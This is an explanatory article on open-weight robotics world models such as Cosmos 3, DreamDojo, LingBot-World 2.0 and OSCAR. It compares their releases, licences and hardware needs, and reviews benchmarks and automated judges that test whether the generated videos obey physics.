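*Open source* is a stricter term than *open-weight*. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the usual definition for software, published a definition for AI in October 2024. It requires the code, the parameters, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, all on terms that allow use for any purpose.

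Companies and the press use "open source" more loosely. *Advancing Open-source World Models* (2026), the paper on the first LingBot-World model, calls the model "fully open-sourced" because its developers released the code and weights. Open-source licences must allow commercial use. The licence for LingBot-World 2.0 forbids it, but a trade press headline still read *Robbyant open-sources LingBot-World 2.0 for live video* (Salivio, 2026).

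The code page for DreamDojo, the NVIDIA-led model pretrained on video from head-mounted cameras, lists weights in two sizes, code for pretraining and post-training, recordings of the GR-1 humanoid robot, and the evaluation sets (*DreamDojo*, 2026). Few developers publish as much. But Gao, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *DreamDojo*, used 44,711 hours of video for pretraining, and 43,827 of those hours come from an in-house collection that the code page does not list. The largest public part is EgoDex, with 829 hours, so an outsider who runs the published pretraining code has about 2% of the original data. Outsiders can still adapt the model to a new robot, but they cannot repeat the pretraining or check how often the original videos show a particular event, such as an object falling off a table.

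The model card for NVIDIA's Cosmos 3 lists 393 dataset entries, some public and some private. The public data includes 340 million samples of YouTube video, and the private data includes 7 million samples of first-person video. First-person video of human hands makes up two thirds of the hours with recorded actions, so outsiders probably lack much of the data from which the model learned to follow actions. NVIDIA calls Cosmos 3 the first "fully open" model of its kind, but that description fits the weights and tools better than the data.

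OSCAR, a small robot world model, comes closest to the strict definition. Wu and Gao (2026) say they release its code, data and trained checkpoints. They could do so because they drew all their data from existing datasets of robots and human hands, filtering 2,165,359 episodes down to 180,657.

### The main releases in late 2026

NVIDIA has the largest family of downloadable world models. Its summary page *LLM Info*, last updated in August 2026, lists Cosmos 3 in three sizes. Nano and Super came out on 31 May. Edge, the smallest, followed in July, according to SiliconANGLE's *Nvidia launches Cosmos 3 Edge model and expands its physical AI push* (2026). The other entries draw mainly on the developers' own model cards, code pages and papers. B stands for billion parameters.

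| Model | Developer and date | Size | Type | Inputs | Licence | Not in the release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cosmos 3 Edge, Nano, Super | NVIDIA, May–July 2026 | 4B, 16B, 64B | World-action model | Text, images, video, actions; sound for the larger two | OpenMDW-1.1 | Private head-camera, driving and robot data |
| Cosmos 3 interactive models | NVIDIA, October–November 2026 | 16B | Video in short chunks | Robot actions, simulator video or driving maps, depending on the model | OpenMDW-1.1 | In-house captioning models |
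| DreamDojo | NVIDIA and universities, February 2026 | 2B, 14B | Action-conditioned video | Image, text, robot actions | NVIDIA Open Model License | 43,827 hours of human video |
| LingBot-World 2.0 | Robbyant (Ant Group), July 2026 | 14B | Interactive video | Image, text, movement track | CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | Deployment code, training data |
| OSCAR | Peking University, University of Michigan and NVIDIA, 2026 | 2B | Action-conditioned video | Image, text, drawn robot skeleton | Base model: NVIDIA Open Model License | Nothing major, by its developers' account |
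| DW05 | Dexmal, July 2026 | Not stated | World-action model | Text, images, video, robot state, actions | Licence file in the repository | Value component, pretraining data |
| Praxis-1 | Runway, November 2026 | 27B | World-action model | Camera images, instruction | Apache 2.0 | Pretraining code and data |
| V-JEPA 2 | Meta, June 2025 | About 1B, plus a 0.3B predictor | Joint-embedding predictor | Video; for robots also arm pose and actions | MIT for most of the code | The assembled video collection |

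The base Cosmos model cannot respond to a policy that chooses each action after seeing the previous frame, because the model's early frames can depend on later actions. The interactive Cosmos models remove this limitation. *Interactive World Simulation with Cosmos for Physical AI* (2026) describes how NVIDIA retrained Nano so that each chunk of video depends only on earlier chunks and the current controls, and reduced denoising to four steps.

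There are three such simulators. Sim-Bimanual predicts video from robot or camera movements. Sim-Transfer turns video rendered by a physics simulator, such as depth maps or outlines, into realistic footage. The physics simulator's equations determine a cup's position, for example, and the network supplies only its appearance. Sim-Auto does something similar for driving, with up to 11 cameras and a laser scanner. NVIDIA derived Sim-Auto from a slower model, Transfer-Auto, which remains useful for producing training data offline.

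Sim-Auto trades quality for speed. *NVIDIA, 행동과 제어 입력에 반응해 다음 장면을 생성하는 Cosmos 3 월드 시뮬레이션* (Park Jeong-hwan, 2026), a write-up on the Korean PyTorch forum, reports that Sim-Auto does worse than Transfer-Auto on image quality and laser-scanner measures. On overall video quality and agreement between cameras, it does worse than even the previous generation. NVIDIA's own report leaves the question of whether these simulators are good enough for training and evaluating policies to separate closed-loop tests.

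A downloaded model can also perform worse than its advertised demonstration. The model card for Robbyant's LingBot-World 2.0 advertises 720p video at 60 frames per second, but its example command produces 480p video on eight GPUs. Robbyant says it does not plan to release its deployment code and points users to two outside projects instead. The accompanying paper, *Infinite Worlds with Versatile Interactions* (Gao, 2026), also describes a 1.3B version for a single GPU, but the card's download table links only to a 14B model.

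Dexmal's *DW05* (2026) describes three components, for video, actions and the value of a state, but Dexmal has promised the value component only for a later release. Until then, users can generate several possible futures but need their own way to score them.

### The video generators underneath

Training a video generator from scratch takes an enormous amount of video and computation, so developers built most of these models by adding robot actions to an existing general video generator. A popular choice is Wan2.2, which Alibaba released in July 2025 under Apache 2.0. Dianjing is built on MiniMax H3, which it keeps frozen.

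Several models are built on Cosmos-Predict2.5, an earlier NVIDIA generator. DreamDojo's developers trained it on human video and then on particular robots, including the Unitree G1 humanoid. An outside group then trained the G1 version further on 258 of its own episodes. Its model card, *DreamDojo 2B G1 + SONIC (Continued Post-training)*, reports that the model adapted within about 1,000 training steps and could then render a previously unfamiliar movement, kneeling with a box. This model is the result of at least three rounds of training by different teams, and most of the video used to train it is unavailable. OSCAR was built separately from Cosmos-Predict2.5.

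The other lineage begins with Wan2.2. Robbyant built LingBot-World 2.0 on its codebase, and *LingBot-World-v2 14B causal-fast* is a hobbyist version compressed for consumer graphics cards. DW05 also has a Wan backbone. *ABot World 0 5B LF*, another interactive model, ships with Wan2.2's video compressor and credits the Wan project.

The two lineages share that compressor, usually called a tokenizer. Gao and colleagues write that Cosmos-Predict2.5 uses the Wan2.2 tokenizer, and Wu and Gao report that OSCAR uses the Wan 2.1 version. NVIDIA's interactive Cosmos models can also use the Wan 2.2 decoder. If the tokenizer loses a detail, such as the thin rim of a glass, training the rest of the model on robot data cannot fully restore it.

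Alibaba's models also wrote many of the captions. NVIDIA's card for Cosmos 3 lists 1.1 billion captions generated with Qwen3-VL, an Alibaba model that describes images and video, and Wu and Gao used a version of the same model to caption their episodes. Two teams using different world models can therefore still depend on the same company's software to compress video and describe what it shows.

A growing number of models are exceptions. Praxis-1 builds on Runway's own video pretraining, and V-JEPA 2 has its own encoder. In July 2026 the LingBot developers released *LingBot-Video* (2026), a generator for robotics that they trained from scratch on web video and more than 70,000 hours of recordings of physical tasks. Most robotics groups lack the resources to train a new backbone, but they seldom need to, as Wu and Gao showed by training OSCAR on a single GPU.

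### What the licences allow

For a robot manufacturer the first thing to check is commercial use, which rules out LingBot-World 2.0. The other main licences permit it.

| Licence | Example | Commercial use | Conditions for passing the model on | Warranty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apache 2.0 | Praxis-1 | Yes | Include the licence and notices, mark changed files | None |
| OpenMDW-1.1 | Cosmos 3 | Yes | Include the licence and notices of origin | None |
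| NVIDIA Open Model License | DreamDojo | Yes | Include the licence, credit NVIDIA, in many cases display "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" | None, and the user indemnifies NVIDIA |
| CC BY-NC-SA 4.0 | LingBot-World 2.0 | No | Give credit, use the same licence for adaptations | None |

Apache 2.0 and OpenMDW are among the most permissive licences. Apache 2.0 dates from 2004 and was written for ordinary software. OpenMDW, which the Linux Foundation introduced in 2025, covers weights, code, data and documentation. Its first version attached no conditions to the model's outputs and ended a user's rights only if the user sued someone over patents in the model.

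The earlier NVIDIA Open Model License also allows commercial use, but with more conditions. It covers the *DreamDojo* weights, according to NVIDIA's model card. Under the version dated October 2025, a user who disables a safety guardrail without substituting a similar one automatically loses all rights to the model. NVIDIA may change the terms to meet legal requirements, and users must then accept the new terms or stop using the model. They must also follow NVIDIA's ethics rules.

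The requirement to display a "Built on NVIDIA Cosmos" notice applies to any multimodal model under that licence, and to anyone who uses such a model's outputs to train another AI model. On a plain reading, a company that generates videos with DreamDojo and trains a cup-handling policy on them has to display the notice on a website or in the product documentation, even though the robot contains no NVIDIA weights.

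NVIDIA's newer license, the Open Model Agreement of April 2026 (NVIDIA, 2026), dropped the guardrail clause and made the grant irrevocable unless the user sues over patents or copyright. It kept the indemnity, which requires users to cover NVIDIA's losses if a third party brings a claim against NVIDIA over their use of the model. Apache 2.0 requires an indemnity only from those who choose to offer their own warranty or support when they redistribute the software.

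The licence on a derived model can be stricter than the licence on its backbone. LingBot-World 2.0, for example, bans commercial use, although it comes from a line that began under Apache 2.0. A company that needs commercial rights can go back to Wan2.2 and train its own version. It is less clear whether the ban covers a commercial policy trained on videos that LingBot generates, because the licence was not written with model outputs in mind, so a cautious company would pick another model.

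None of these licences guarantees that the model's predictions are correct. The recipient has to check them and bears the consequences if they are wrong.

### What hardware they need

Memory is the first limit. NVIDIA tests Cosmos 3 in BF16, a number format that uses two bytes per parameter, so a 16B model needs 32 GB for its weights alone. This agrees with the 32–34 GB files Park lists for the interactive models. The second column below shows the same calculation for the others.

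| Model | Weights at two bytes each | Reported hardware |
|---|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2 with robot predictor | Under 3 GB | One GPU |
| OSCAR (2B) | 4 GB | One GH200, 2.2 frames per second |
| Cosmos 3 Edge (4B) | 8 GB | Computers on board a robot |
| LingBot-World 2.0 (14B) | 28 GB | Eight GPUs in the official example |
| Cosmos 3 Nano (16B) | 32 GB | One H200 server GPU, or 12 GB with offloading |
| Praxis-1 (27B) | 54 GB | From an H100 down to an RTX 5090 or Jetson Thor |
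| Cosmos 3 Super (64B) | 128 GB | Data-centre GPUs |

Software can get around the memory limit, but generation is slow. A November tutorial (NVIDIA, 2026) runs Nano on an RTX 5070, a gaming card with 12 GB of memory, by keeping most of the weights in the computer's main memory (about 128 GB on the test machines) and moving them to the card as needed. A 720p clip of 189 frames, just under eight seconds long, takes 2,625 seconds, or about 44 minutes. That is fast enough for inspecting a few predicted pushes of a cup, but one card would need about 304 days to generate ten thousand such clips.

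An interactive model needs GPU memory for both its weights and a record of recent frames, which it uses to generate the next ones. According to the model card for the compressed version of LingBot, this record takes up about 21 GB at the official settings, nearly twice the size of the compressed weights file (11.7 GB). To run the model on an 8 GB GPU, users have to shrink the picture to 256 × 448 pixels and keep fewer past frames, which leaves the model with less information about what happened earlier.

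Real-time use still requires data-centre hardware. Sim-Bimanual generates 48 frames per second at 640 × 352 pixels on one GB300, one of NVIDIA's most powerful GPUs, which exceeds the video's playback rate of 30 frames per second. Part of that speed comes from a lighter decoder, since the model generates only 35 frames per second with the Wan 2.2 decoder. In a separate test, the lighter decoder lowered the quality score from 71.8 to 70.9. Sim-Transfer generates about 16 frames per second on one GB200, and Sim-Auto generates 16.7 frames per second on sixteen GB200s with seven cameras and a laser scanner.

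### The closed systems

Some of the best-known world models cannot be downloaded. One is Genie 3, which Google DeepMind announced in August 2025. It turns a text prompt into a scene that a person can explore in real time. In January 2026, Google opened a web prototype to paying subscribers in the United States, who could create and explore worlds but could not connect a robot arm's commands to the model or train it on their own recordings. *Advancing Open-source World Models* rates Genie 3 equal to the first LingBot-World on resolution and length of generation, and lower on how much moves in the scene, though this is a competitor's assessment.

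In December 2025, Google DeepMind described a robot simulator based on its video generator Veo. The simulator predicts what a robot's cameras would show as a policy controls the robot. Outsiders can read the paper and pay to make ordinary videos with Veo, but they cannot download the robot version to repeat the paper's tests. Runway announced its general world models the same month and offered the robotics version to developers on request.

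Open weights let a robot developer do three things that hosted access usually doesn't. The developer can keep the same version for years, so tests from March and October are comparable. They can keep footage from a customer's factory on their own machines, and they can retrain the model for a new gripper without asking permission. Several open models are also available through hosted services, so developers can use them without their own GPUs. NVIDIA hosts Nano for trial use, and a company called Reactor hosts Praxis-1.

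It is hard to say whether the closed systems are ahead for robotics, and by how much. A fair comparison would have to use the same robot, starting images and actions in each model, and outsiders cannot set that up.

### Why companies publish the weights

Developers give several reasons for releasing weights. NVIDIA says it opened Cosmos 3 to make physical AI development "more open and reproducible". Runway argues in *Praxis-1 Is Now Available* (2026) that hardware makers need to run, inspect and adapt a model on their own terms, and that American leadership in the field depends on American models being more open. The developers of the first LingBot-World wanted to spur innovation in the wider community.

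Companies can have commercial reasons as well as these. NVIDIA supports Cosmos 3 only on its own GPUs, so each company that adopts the free model is more likely to buy NVIDIA hardware. NVIDIA's *10M Downloads and Counting* reports 10 million downloads of Cosmos models, but this figure doesn't measure how many robots use them. Runway sells hosted models and deployment help, and is a founding member of NVIDIA's Cosmos Coalition, whose members contribute models and research and train on NVIDIA's cloud. Robbyant's non-commercial licence lets researchers improve LingBot-World 2.0 but prevents rivals from selling it.

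## Do the predicted videos obey physics?

A world model's prediction is physically plausible if nothing in it breaks the laws of physics, for example by floating, vanishing or passing through a solid object. Suppose a generated clip shows a gripper closing beside a cup, and the cup rises with it anyway. The clip can look flawless at a glance, but a policy trained on many clips like it could learn to try lifting cups without gripping them.

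A video's realistic appearance is a poor guide to whether it obeys physics. *Do generative video models understand physical principles?* (Motamed, Culp and colleagues, 2025) tested eight video generators and found that physical accuracy was unrelated to visual realism. Researchers measure physical accuracy in four main ways: they compare predictions with recordings, film special experiments, measure how far impossible events depart from a model's predictions, or have people or other models judge the videos.

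### Comparing a prediction with a recording

The simplest test starts the world model from the first frame of a real recording and compares its video with the rest of that recording. *Peak signal-to-noise ratio* (PSNR) compares the two pixel by pixel. If brightness runs from 0 to 1,

MSE = average of (predicted − real)²

PSNR = −10 · log₁₀(MSE)

A higher PSNR is better, and each three-point increase means the mean squared error (MSE) is about halved. Suppose a cup covers 1% of the image, differs from the background by 0.5 on a brightness scale of 0 to 1, and falls off the table out of view. A model that predicts the cup stays on the table has an MSE of 0.01 × 0.5² = 0.0025, which gives a PSNR of 26. A model that predicts the fall correctly but makes the whole picture 0.05 too dark has an MSE of 0.05² = 0.0025, so it gets the same PSNR.

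*Learned perceptual image patch similarity* (LPIPS) runs both frames through a pretrained image-recognition network and compares the network's internal features f instead of the pixels:

LPIPS = Σ over layers ℓ of the average over positions of ‖ w_ℓ · (f_ℓ(predicted) − f_ℓ(real)) ‖²

Researchers fitted the weights w to people's judgments of which images look alike. A lower LPIPS score is better. LPIPS penalizes small changes in lighting less than PSNR does, but it still measures resemblance, so a frame that shows a cup floating in midair can still score well.

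*Fréchet video distance* (FVD) compares a whole set of generated videos with a set of real ones. A pretrained video network turns each video into a list of features, and the program computes the mean μ and covariance Σ of the features in the real set (r) and the generated set (g):

FVD = ‖μ_r − μ_g‖² + Tr( Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½ )

A lower FVD is also better. FVD compares sets of videos, so swapping two predictions between test cases doesn't change the score. If a model predicts that a cup falls in the trial where it stayed up, and that it stays up in the trial where it fell, these errors may barely affect the score.

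A better score on these measures means that the predicted video looks more like the reference video, but doesn't necessarily mean that it follows physics more closely. *Cosmos 3* reports that training on first-person human video before adapting the model to the AgiBot robot raised PSNR by about 1.3 to 1.6 points, which corresponds to 26–31% less squared error. That improvement could come from better prediction of the arm, the table or the object in the gripper.

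A single recording is also an unfair standard when several outcomes are possible. Suppose the cup is equally likely to fall or stay, and a pixel is 1 if it stays and 0 if it falls. Predicting either outcome gives an expected squared error of 0.5 at that pixel, while always predicting 0.5 gives 0.25, so a half-transparent cup that could not exist gets a better PSNR. The comparison is fairer when the model receives the robot's recorded actions, since these largely determine how the arm moves.

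Even when no recording exists, software can check whether a generated scene is geometrically consistent. Oh and Yun (2026), in *Reference-Free Assessment of Physical Consistency in World Model-based Video Generation*, combine a program that reconstructs the scene in three dimensions with one that tracks pixels between frames, and score how inconsistent successive frames are. The method detects an arm that grows thicker as it moves, but it gives good scores to clips in which the robot misses the object, because nothing in them is distorted.

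Oh and Yun used the score to select the most consistent rollouts of a robot policy in five tasks. The policy's success rate averaged 74.6% in those rollouts, 66.2% in randomly chosen ones, and 79% on the real robot. These averages overstate the improvement, because the gap to the real robot within each task shrank on average only from 20 points to 18. For stacking cups, selection raised the estimate from 63% to 79%, further from the real robot's 45%.

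### Filmed experiments

Motamed and colleagues built their benchmark, Physics-IQ, around events that are unlikely to be common in a model's training data. They filmed 66 experiments with solids, liquids, light, heat and magnets. In one, a row of dominoes topples towards a rubber duck standing in the middle of the row. In another, either a kettlebell or a sheet of paper drops onto a pillow. Three fixed cameras recorded each experiment twice, producing 396 eight-second videos. A model receives the first three seconds of a video, or only the last frame of that segment, usually with a text description, and generates the next five seconds.

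The scoring program marks the pixels that change from frame to frame, in both the real and the generated video, and computes how much the two moving areas overlap (*intersection over union*, or IoU):

IoU = area that moves in both videos / area that moves in either

If the real cup slides across 100 squares of the image, the predicted cup across 80, and they share 60, the IoU is 60 / (100 + 80 − 60) = 0.5. One version of the IoU ignores timing, a second compares the videos frame by frame, and a third accounts for how much movement there is at each place. A predicted cup that follows the right path half a second late scores well on the first and badly on the second. The fourth measure is the mean squared error (MSE). Two real takes of the same experiment never match exactly, so the benchmark defines 100% as the level of agreement between them.

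The best model in the first tests scored 29.5%. In 2026, NVIDIA reported that Cosmos 3 Super scored 59.7 when given all three seconds and 43.8 when given one frame. The smaller Nano scored 50.2 and 40.2. Giving Nano only one frame thus lowers its score by ten points, and one frame is all that NVIDIA's published rollout script passes from each chunk to the next.

An audit then found problems in the benchmark itself. According to Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026), in *Physics-IQ Verified*, 69 of the 198 test prompts were wrong or unclear, and 59 videos contained movement unrelated to the experiment. One prompt described a ball rolling towards a rubber duck without indicating its speed, so neither a person nor a model could know whether it would get there. The researchers rewrote the prompts, removed the stray movement and gave each video its own score:

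score = ¼ · [ sum over the three IoUs of min(1, IoU_model / IoU_second take) + min(1, MSE_second take / MSE_model) ]

These corrections changed the ranking of six models, dropping Wan2.2 from first to third and P-Video from fourth to last. The table shows the audit's corrected scores and newer ones from *SPAR* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026). Both columns are for models that take a single frame as input.

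| Model | Audit, June 2026 | *SPAR*, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMax-H3 | – | 40.6 |
| Grok Imagine Video | 34.8 | – |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 33.4 | 34.8 |
| Wan2.2 (14B) | 32.2 | – |
| Wan2.2 (5B) | – | 30.8 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 29.1 | 33.1 |
| Sora 2 | 26.5 | – |
| P-Video | 25.3 | – |
| CogVideoX1.5-5B | – | 18.0 |

Nano's two scores differ by four points, and its score in the audit varied by about 2.4 points from run to run, so gaps of two or three points in the table mean little. The score of Sora 2, a hosted model from OpenAI, changed much more. On the original prompts and scoring, it fell from 42.8 in October 2025 to 12.7 in April 2026, partly because the model had begun to move a camera that should have stayed still.

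Physics-IQ gives the best evidence on whether a generator can continue a real physical event, but its overlap measures capture only where something moves, not what it is. A cup that turns into a bowl while following the correct path therefore loses points only on the MSE. The benchmark also doesn't check whether energy or momentum is conserved, and it penalises valid outcomes that differ from the real video. It includes no robots, and success with dominoes does not guarantee that a model can predict a grasp.

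### Surprise at impossible events

Psychologists study what infants know about objects by showing them impossible events and seeing whether they look for longer. Researchers can test a world model in a similar way without asking it to draw anything. The model watches part of a video and predicts the features of the next frames, and its *surprise* is the prediction error, for example

E = 1 − cosine similarity(predicted features, observed features)

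One test gives a model two matched videos. In the first, a cup passes behind a box and comes out the other side, while in the second it never reappears. The model passes if its prediction error is higher for the second, impossible video. The test suits joint-embedding models such as V-JEPA 2, which produce no images to inspect.

IntPhys 2, which Meta researchers published in 2025, uses controlled possible and impossible events to test four principles: objects continue to exist when hidden, keep their properties, move along continuous paths, and do not pass through each other. Earlier work, which Zhang and colleagues cite, found that models trained to predict features respond to objects that vanish or change shape. None of the four principles concerns weight or friction, so a model could pass every test and still predict that a full cup slides as easily as an empty one.

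Surprise can also be used to pick the best of several generated videos. A method called WMReward selects the one that V-JEPA 2 predicts most accurately, and NVIDIA reports that this raised Cosmos 3 Super's single-frame Physics-IQ score from 43.8 to 48.9. But a low prediction error can mean that little happens in the video. For a prompt describing a statue turning under a spotlight, WMReward picked a clip in which the statue hardly moved.

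To correct for this, Zhang and colleagues take frames from each video, repeat each one to make a frozen clip, and measure V-JEPA 2's error on those as well. The basic score is

B = E(frozen clips) − E(video)

Suppose a nearly static clip has an error of 0.10 and its frozen version 0.08, while a clip of a turning statue has an error of 0.20 and its frozen version 0.25. The static clip does better on raw error. Subtracting each clip's error from that of its frozen version gives corrected scores of −0.02 for the static clip and +0.05 for the statue clip, so the statue clip does better after the correction.

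The full method, SPAR, adds terms that emphasise local errors and changes over time. Zhang and colleagues used it to choose among three MiniMax-H3 videos for each test case. On the corrected Physics-IQ, random choice scores 40.6, WMReward 42.9 and SPAR 44.5. On PhyGenBench, a set of 160 prompts about physical laws, the scores are 62.1, 61.9 and 65.0 respectively, so WMReward's raw surprise score did no better than random choice. Even the corrected surprise score only measures agreement with what V-JEPA 2 has learned. A rare but real event can raise the prediction error, and the score misses mistakes in properties that V-JEPA 2 doesn't represent.

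### Human and automated judges

People can spot physical errors without a matching recording or a pair of controlled videos, but human review is slow and expensive. Most large benchmarks therefore judge videos with a vision-language model, which answers questions about video frames.

VideoPhy-2 gives each video two ratings from 1 to 5, one for matching the prompt and one for physical common sense. The main score is the share of videos rated at least 4 on both. Zhang and colleagues tested models on the benchmark's 180 hard prompts, with OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol as the judge. MiniMax-H3 scored 59.8%, HunyuanVideo-1.5 53.3%, the 5B version of Wan2.2 27.2%, the older CogVideoX1.5-5B 22.8% and Cosmos 3 Nano 16.1%.

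Nano came last mainly because its videos matched the prompt poorly. Only 19% of them scored at least 4 for matching the prompt, while 83% scored at least 4 for physical common sense, compared with 73% for the small Wan2.2. A high physics score can also mislead, because a video in which nothing happens breaks no physical laws. When one prompt asked for a snowball that breaks apart in flight, three models got full marks for physics although their videos matched the prompt poorly.

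WorldModelBench uses its own trained judge model to evaluate videos on one question about the instruction, five about physics and two about general quality. One of the physics questions is whether solid objects deform irregularly. The benchmark covers many domains besides robotics.

PAI-Bench has a video generation track with 1,044 pairs of images and prompts, covering robots, vehicles, people, industry, physics and common sense. Half the score is for visual quality, such as smooth motion and attractive frames. The other half comes from a vision-language model that answers yes-or-no questions about physical and factual accuracy. NVIDIA reports 82.8 for Cosmos 3 Super when starting from an image, 82.6 for Google's closed Veo 3.1, and 80.2 for the lowest of the eleven models, the older Wan2.1. With all eleven scores within 2.6 points, it is hard to tell good models apart. NVIDIA could not reproduce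 the results on the public leaderboard, so it used a different judge for its own comparison.

R-Bench is limited to robots. Its 650 cases include manipulation and longer tasks, with robots ranging from single arms to four-legged machines. The score averages task completion (which includes physical plausibility) and visual quality. In NVIDIA's tests, Cosmos 3 Nano scored 58.4%, the 14B version of Wan2.2 50.7% and NVIDIA's earlier Cosmos-Predict2.5 46.4%. The closed Wan 2.6 led with 60.7%.

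NVIDIA added two tests with human judges. In Cosmos HUE, annotators answer up to 20 yes-or-no questions about each video. Real videos score 94.4, and the missing 5.6 points come from unclear questions or human error. Super scores 89.6 and Nano 88.6. Human World Bench uses first-person videos of people handling objects, and its scores vary much more, with Super at 71.9, Nano at 66.9 and the 14B Wan2.2 at 60.7.

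R-Bench's automated scores have a rank correlation of 0.96 with human judgments across 25 models, and PAI-Bench's have a correlation of 0.918 with human rankings. These figures describe averages over many videos, where the judge's mistakes tend to cancel out, so a judge can rank models well and still be unreliable about a single clip. A reliable ranking is enough for choosing between models, but a developer who generates ten thousand clips and wants to discard those with a floating cup needs a reliable verdict on each one.

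### WorldPhy

*WorldPhy* (Chu, Zheng and colleagues, November 2026) tests robot videos in more detail and also checks how often its judge is right about individual videos. The 300 starting images and instructions come from public robot recordings, most real and some simulated. The tasks include grasping, stacking and folding cloth. The robots have one or two arms with grippers or robotic hands, and the cameras are on the wrist, on the head or beside the robot.

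Each video passes or fails on six physical dimensions:

- **Entity consistency:** objects and robot parts do not appear, vanish or multiply.
- **Geometry and material:** rigid things keep their shape.
- **Joints:** connected parts stay attached and move only as their joints allow.
- **Impenetrability:** solid things do not pass through each other.
- **Contact causality:** an object moves with the robot only if the robot has a proper hold on it or is pushing it.
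- **Support dynamics:** unsupported objects fall, at a believable speed, and nothing stops or changes course without a cause.

A seventh check covers whether the video follows the instruction, so a perfect total is 7.

To train a judge, four annotators with robotics experience rated about 2,000 videos from Cosmos 3 Nano, MiniMax H3 and Seedance 2.0. GPT-6 Astra drafted a reason for each violation, and the annotators checked them and discarded the wrong ones. This left more than 12,000 ratings. The team set aside 1,400 for testing and used the rest to fine-tune Qwen3.5-9B, a small vision-language model. The judge tended to overlook subtle violations, so the team gave them double weight in training, which raised its accuracy from 66.8% to 73.7%.

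| Model | Total (of 7) | Contact | Support | Instruction | Gripper tasks | Hand tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kling 3.0 | 6.60 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.99 | 6.37 | 6.83 |
| MiniMax H3 | 6.56 | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.99 | 6.18 | 6.95 |
| Seedance 2.0 | 6.55 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 6.23 | 6.86 |
| Wan2.2-I2V-A14B | 6.26 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.96 | 5.79 | 6.74 |
| LongCat-Video | 5.93 | 0.70 | 0.70 | 0.90 | 5.53 | 6.32 |
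| Kairos3.1-4B | 5.83 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.81 | 5.24 | 6.42 |
| HunyuanVideo-1.5 | 5.47 | 0.60 | 0.59 | 0.87 | 5.21 | 5.73 |
| Cosmos 3 Nano | 4.93 | 0.58 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 4.38 | 5.48 |
| Wan2.2-TI2V-5B | 4.90 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| WoW-1-Wan-14B | 4.76 | 0.55 | 0.55 | 0.77 | 4.38 | 5.15 |
| LTX-2.5 Distilled | 4.08 | 0.39 | 0.39 | 0.89 | 3.79 | 4.38 |
| LTX-2.5 Dev | 3.56 | 0.34 | 0.34 | 0.83 | 3.36 | 3.76 |
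| CogVideoX1.5-5B | 1.10 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.29 | 1.46 | 0.74 |

Contact causality and support dynamics are the two weakest dimensions for all 13 models. The top three score only 0.83 to 0.86 on them, so roughly one video in seven shows an object moving without proper contact. Following instructions is much easier for the models. LTX-2.5 Distilled follows instructions as well as Cosmos 3 Nano but fails on contact in six videos out of ten.

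Each model's scores for contact and support differ by at most 0.007, so the two measures probably overlap a good deal. In one MiniMax H3 video, a cup moves with a gripper that has not closed on it and then hangs in the air, and the judge marks the video down for both contact and support. Counting contact and support as separate weaknesses overstates how much the benchmark has found.

Every model except CogVideoX1.5-5B does worse with grippers than with hands. The training data may explain this, since ordinary video often shows human hands. The camera position may also matter. The six best models all score lowest on wrist views, where the gripper can hide the object it is holding.

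### How reliable the judge is

The trained judge matches 73.7% of the 1,400 human ratings in the test set, while always answering "pass" would match 56%. Its accuracy is 79% on joints and impenetrability. It is least accurate on contact (69.5%) and support (65.8%), the physical dimensions where the models score worst.

General-purpose models did no better overall. Gemini 3.8 Flash agreed with people 71.1% of the time and GPT-6 Astra 66.8%. But Gemini was slightly more accurate than the trained judge on both contact and support. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 48.1%, but a quarter of its answers were in an invalid format and counted as wrong. About 64% of its valid answers were correct. In one video, a spoon rises from a counter with a visible gap between it and one jaw of the gripper. GPT-6 Astra, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini all rated the video as passing on contact.

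Judges built for general video did worse on robots. For each video, Chu, Zheng and colleagues compared the judges' physics scores with the sum of the six human ratings:

| Judge | Correlation with human scores |
|---|---|
| WorldPhy's judge | 0.62 |
| RoboJudge-9B | 0.43 |
| WorldModelBench's judge | 0.30 |
| VideoPhy-2's judge | 0.09 |

WorldModelBench's judge gave full marks to a video in which a robot's rigid fingers flattened as it released a whisk. VideoPhy-2's judge had a correlation of 0.09, so it is close to useless for sorting individual robot videos, though it may still be useful for the everyday actions it was made for.

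Another weakness of WorldPhy's own judge is that it was trained on videos from three of the 13 models it ranks: Cosmos 3, MiniMax H3 and Seedance. Those videos were made from the benchmark's own 300 tasks, and the judge's accuracy was tested on the same three models. It may therefore recognise their typical mistakes better than those of Kling or Wan. The best evidence against a large bias is a test in which the judge predicted which of two videos people would prefer. It was right for 39 of 50 pairs from the three familiar models and 38 of 50 from others. With only 50 pairs in each group, though, each result has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. The test also measures overall preference, not whether the judge detects a missed grasp by an unfamiliar model.

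The order of the leaders means very little. Kling leads MiniMax H3 by about ten checks out of 2,100. Pass-or-fail scoring also counts a brief gap of a few millimetres the same as a cup floating across the room, although only the second would obviously ruin a training clip. The leaders score close to the maximum of 7, and without a score for real recordings, it is unclear how many of the remaining failures are false alarms. Differences of a point or more, such as the one between Wan2.2-I2V-A14B and Cosmos 3 Nano, are harder to dismiss.

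### Why Cosmos 3 does well in one report and badly in another

Cosmos 3 Nano scores 4.93 on WorldPhy and Wan2.2-I2V-A14B scores 6.26. In NVIDIA's own report, Nano is ahead of the same version of Wan on every comparable test.

| Test, starting from an image | Run by | Cosmos 3 Nano | Wan2.2 (14B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PAI-Bench | NVIDIA | 82.7 | 81.3 |
| R-Bench | NVIDIA | 58.4 | 50.7 |
| Cosmos HUE | NVIDIA | 88.6 | 88.4 |
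| Physics-IQ, original scoring | NVIDIA | 40.2 | 38.3 |
| Physics-IQ Verified, rewritten prompts | Rädsch and colleagues | 29.1 | 32.2 |
| Physics-IQ Verified, original prompts | Rädsch and colleagues | 23.3 | 34.8 |
| WorldPhy | Chu, Zheng and colleagues | 4.93 | 6.26 |

The difference in checkpoints explains little of this. NVIDIA's headline results are for the 64B Super, while WorldPhy tested the 16B Nano, but the table shows that Nano also beats Wan in NVIDIA's tests.

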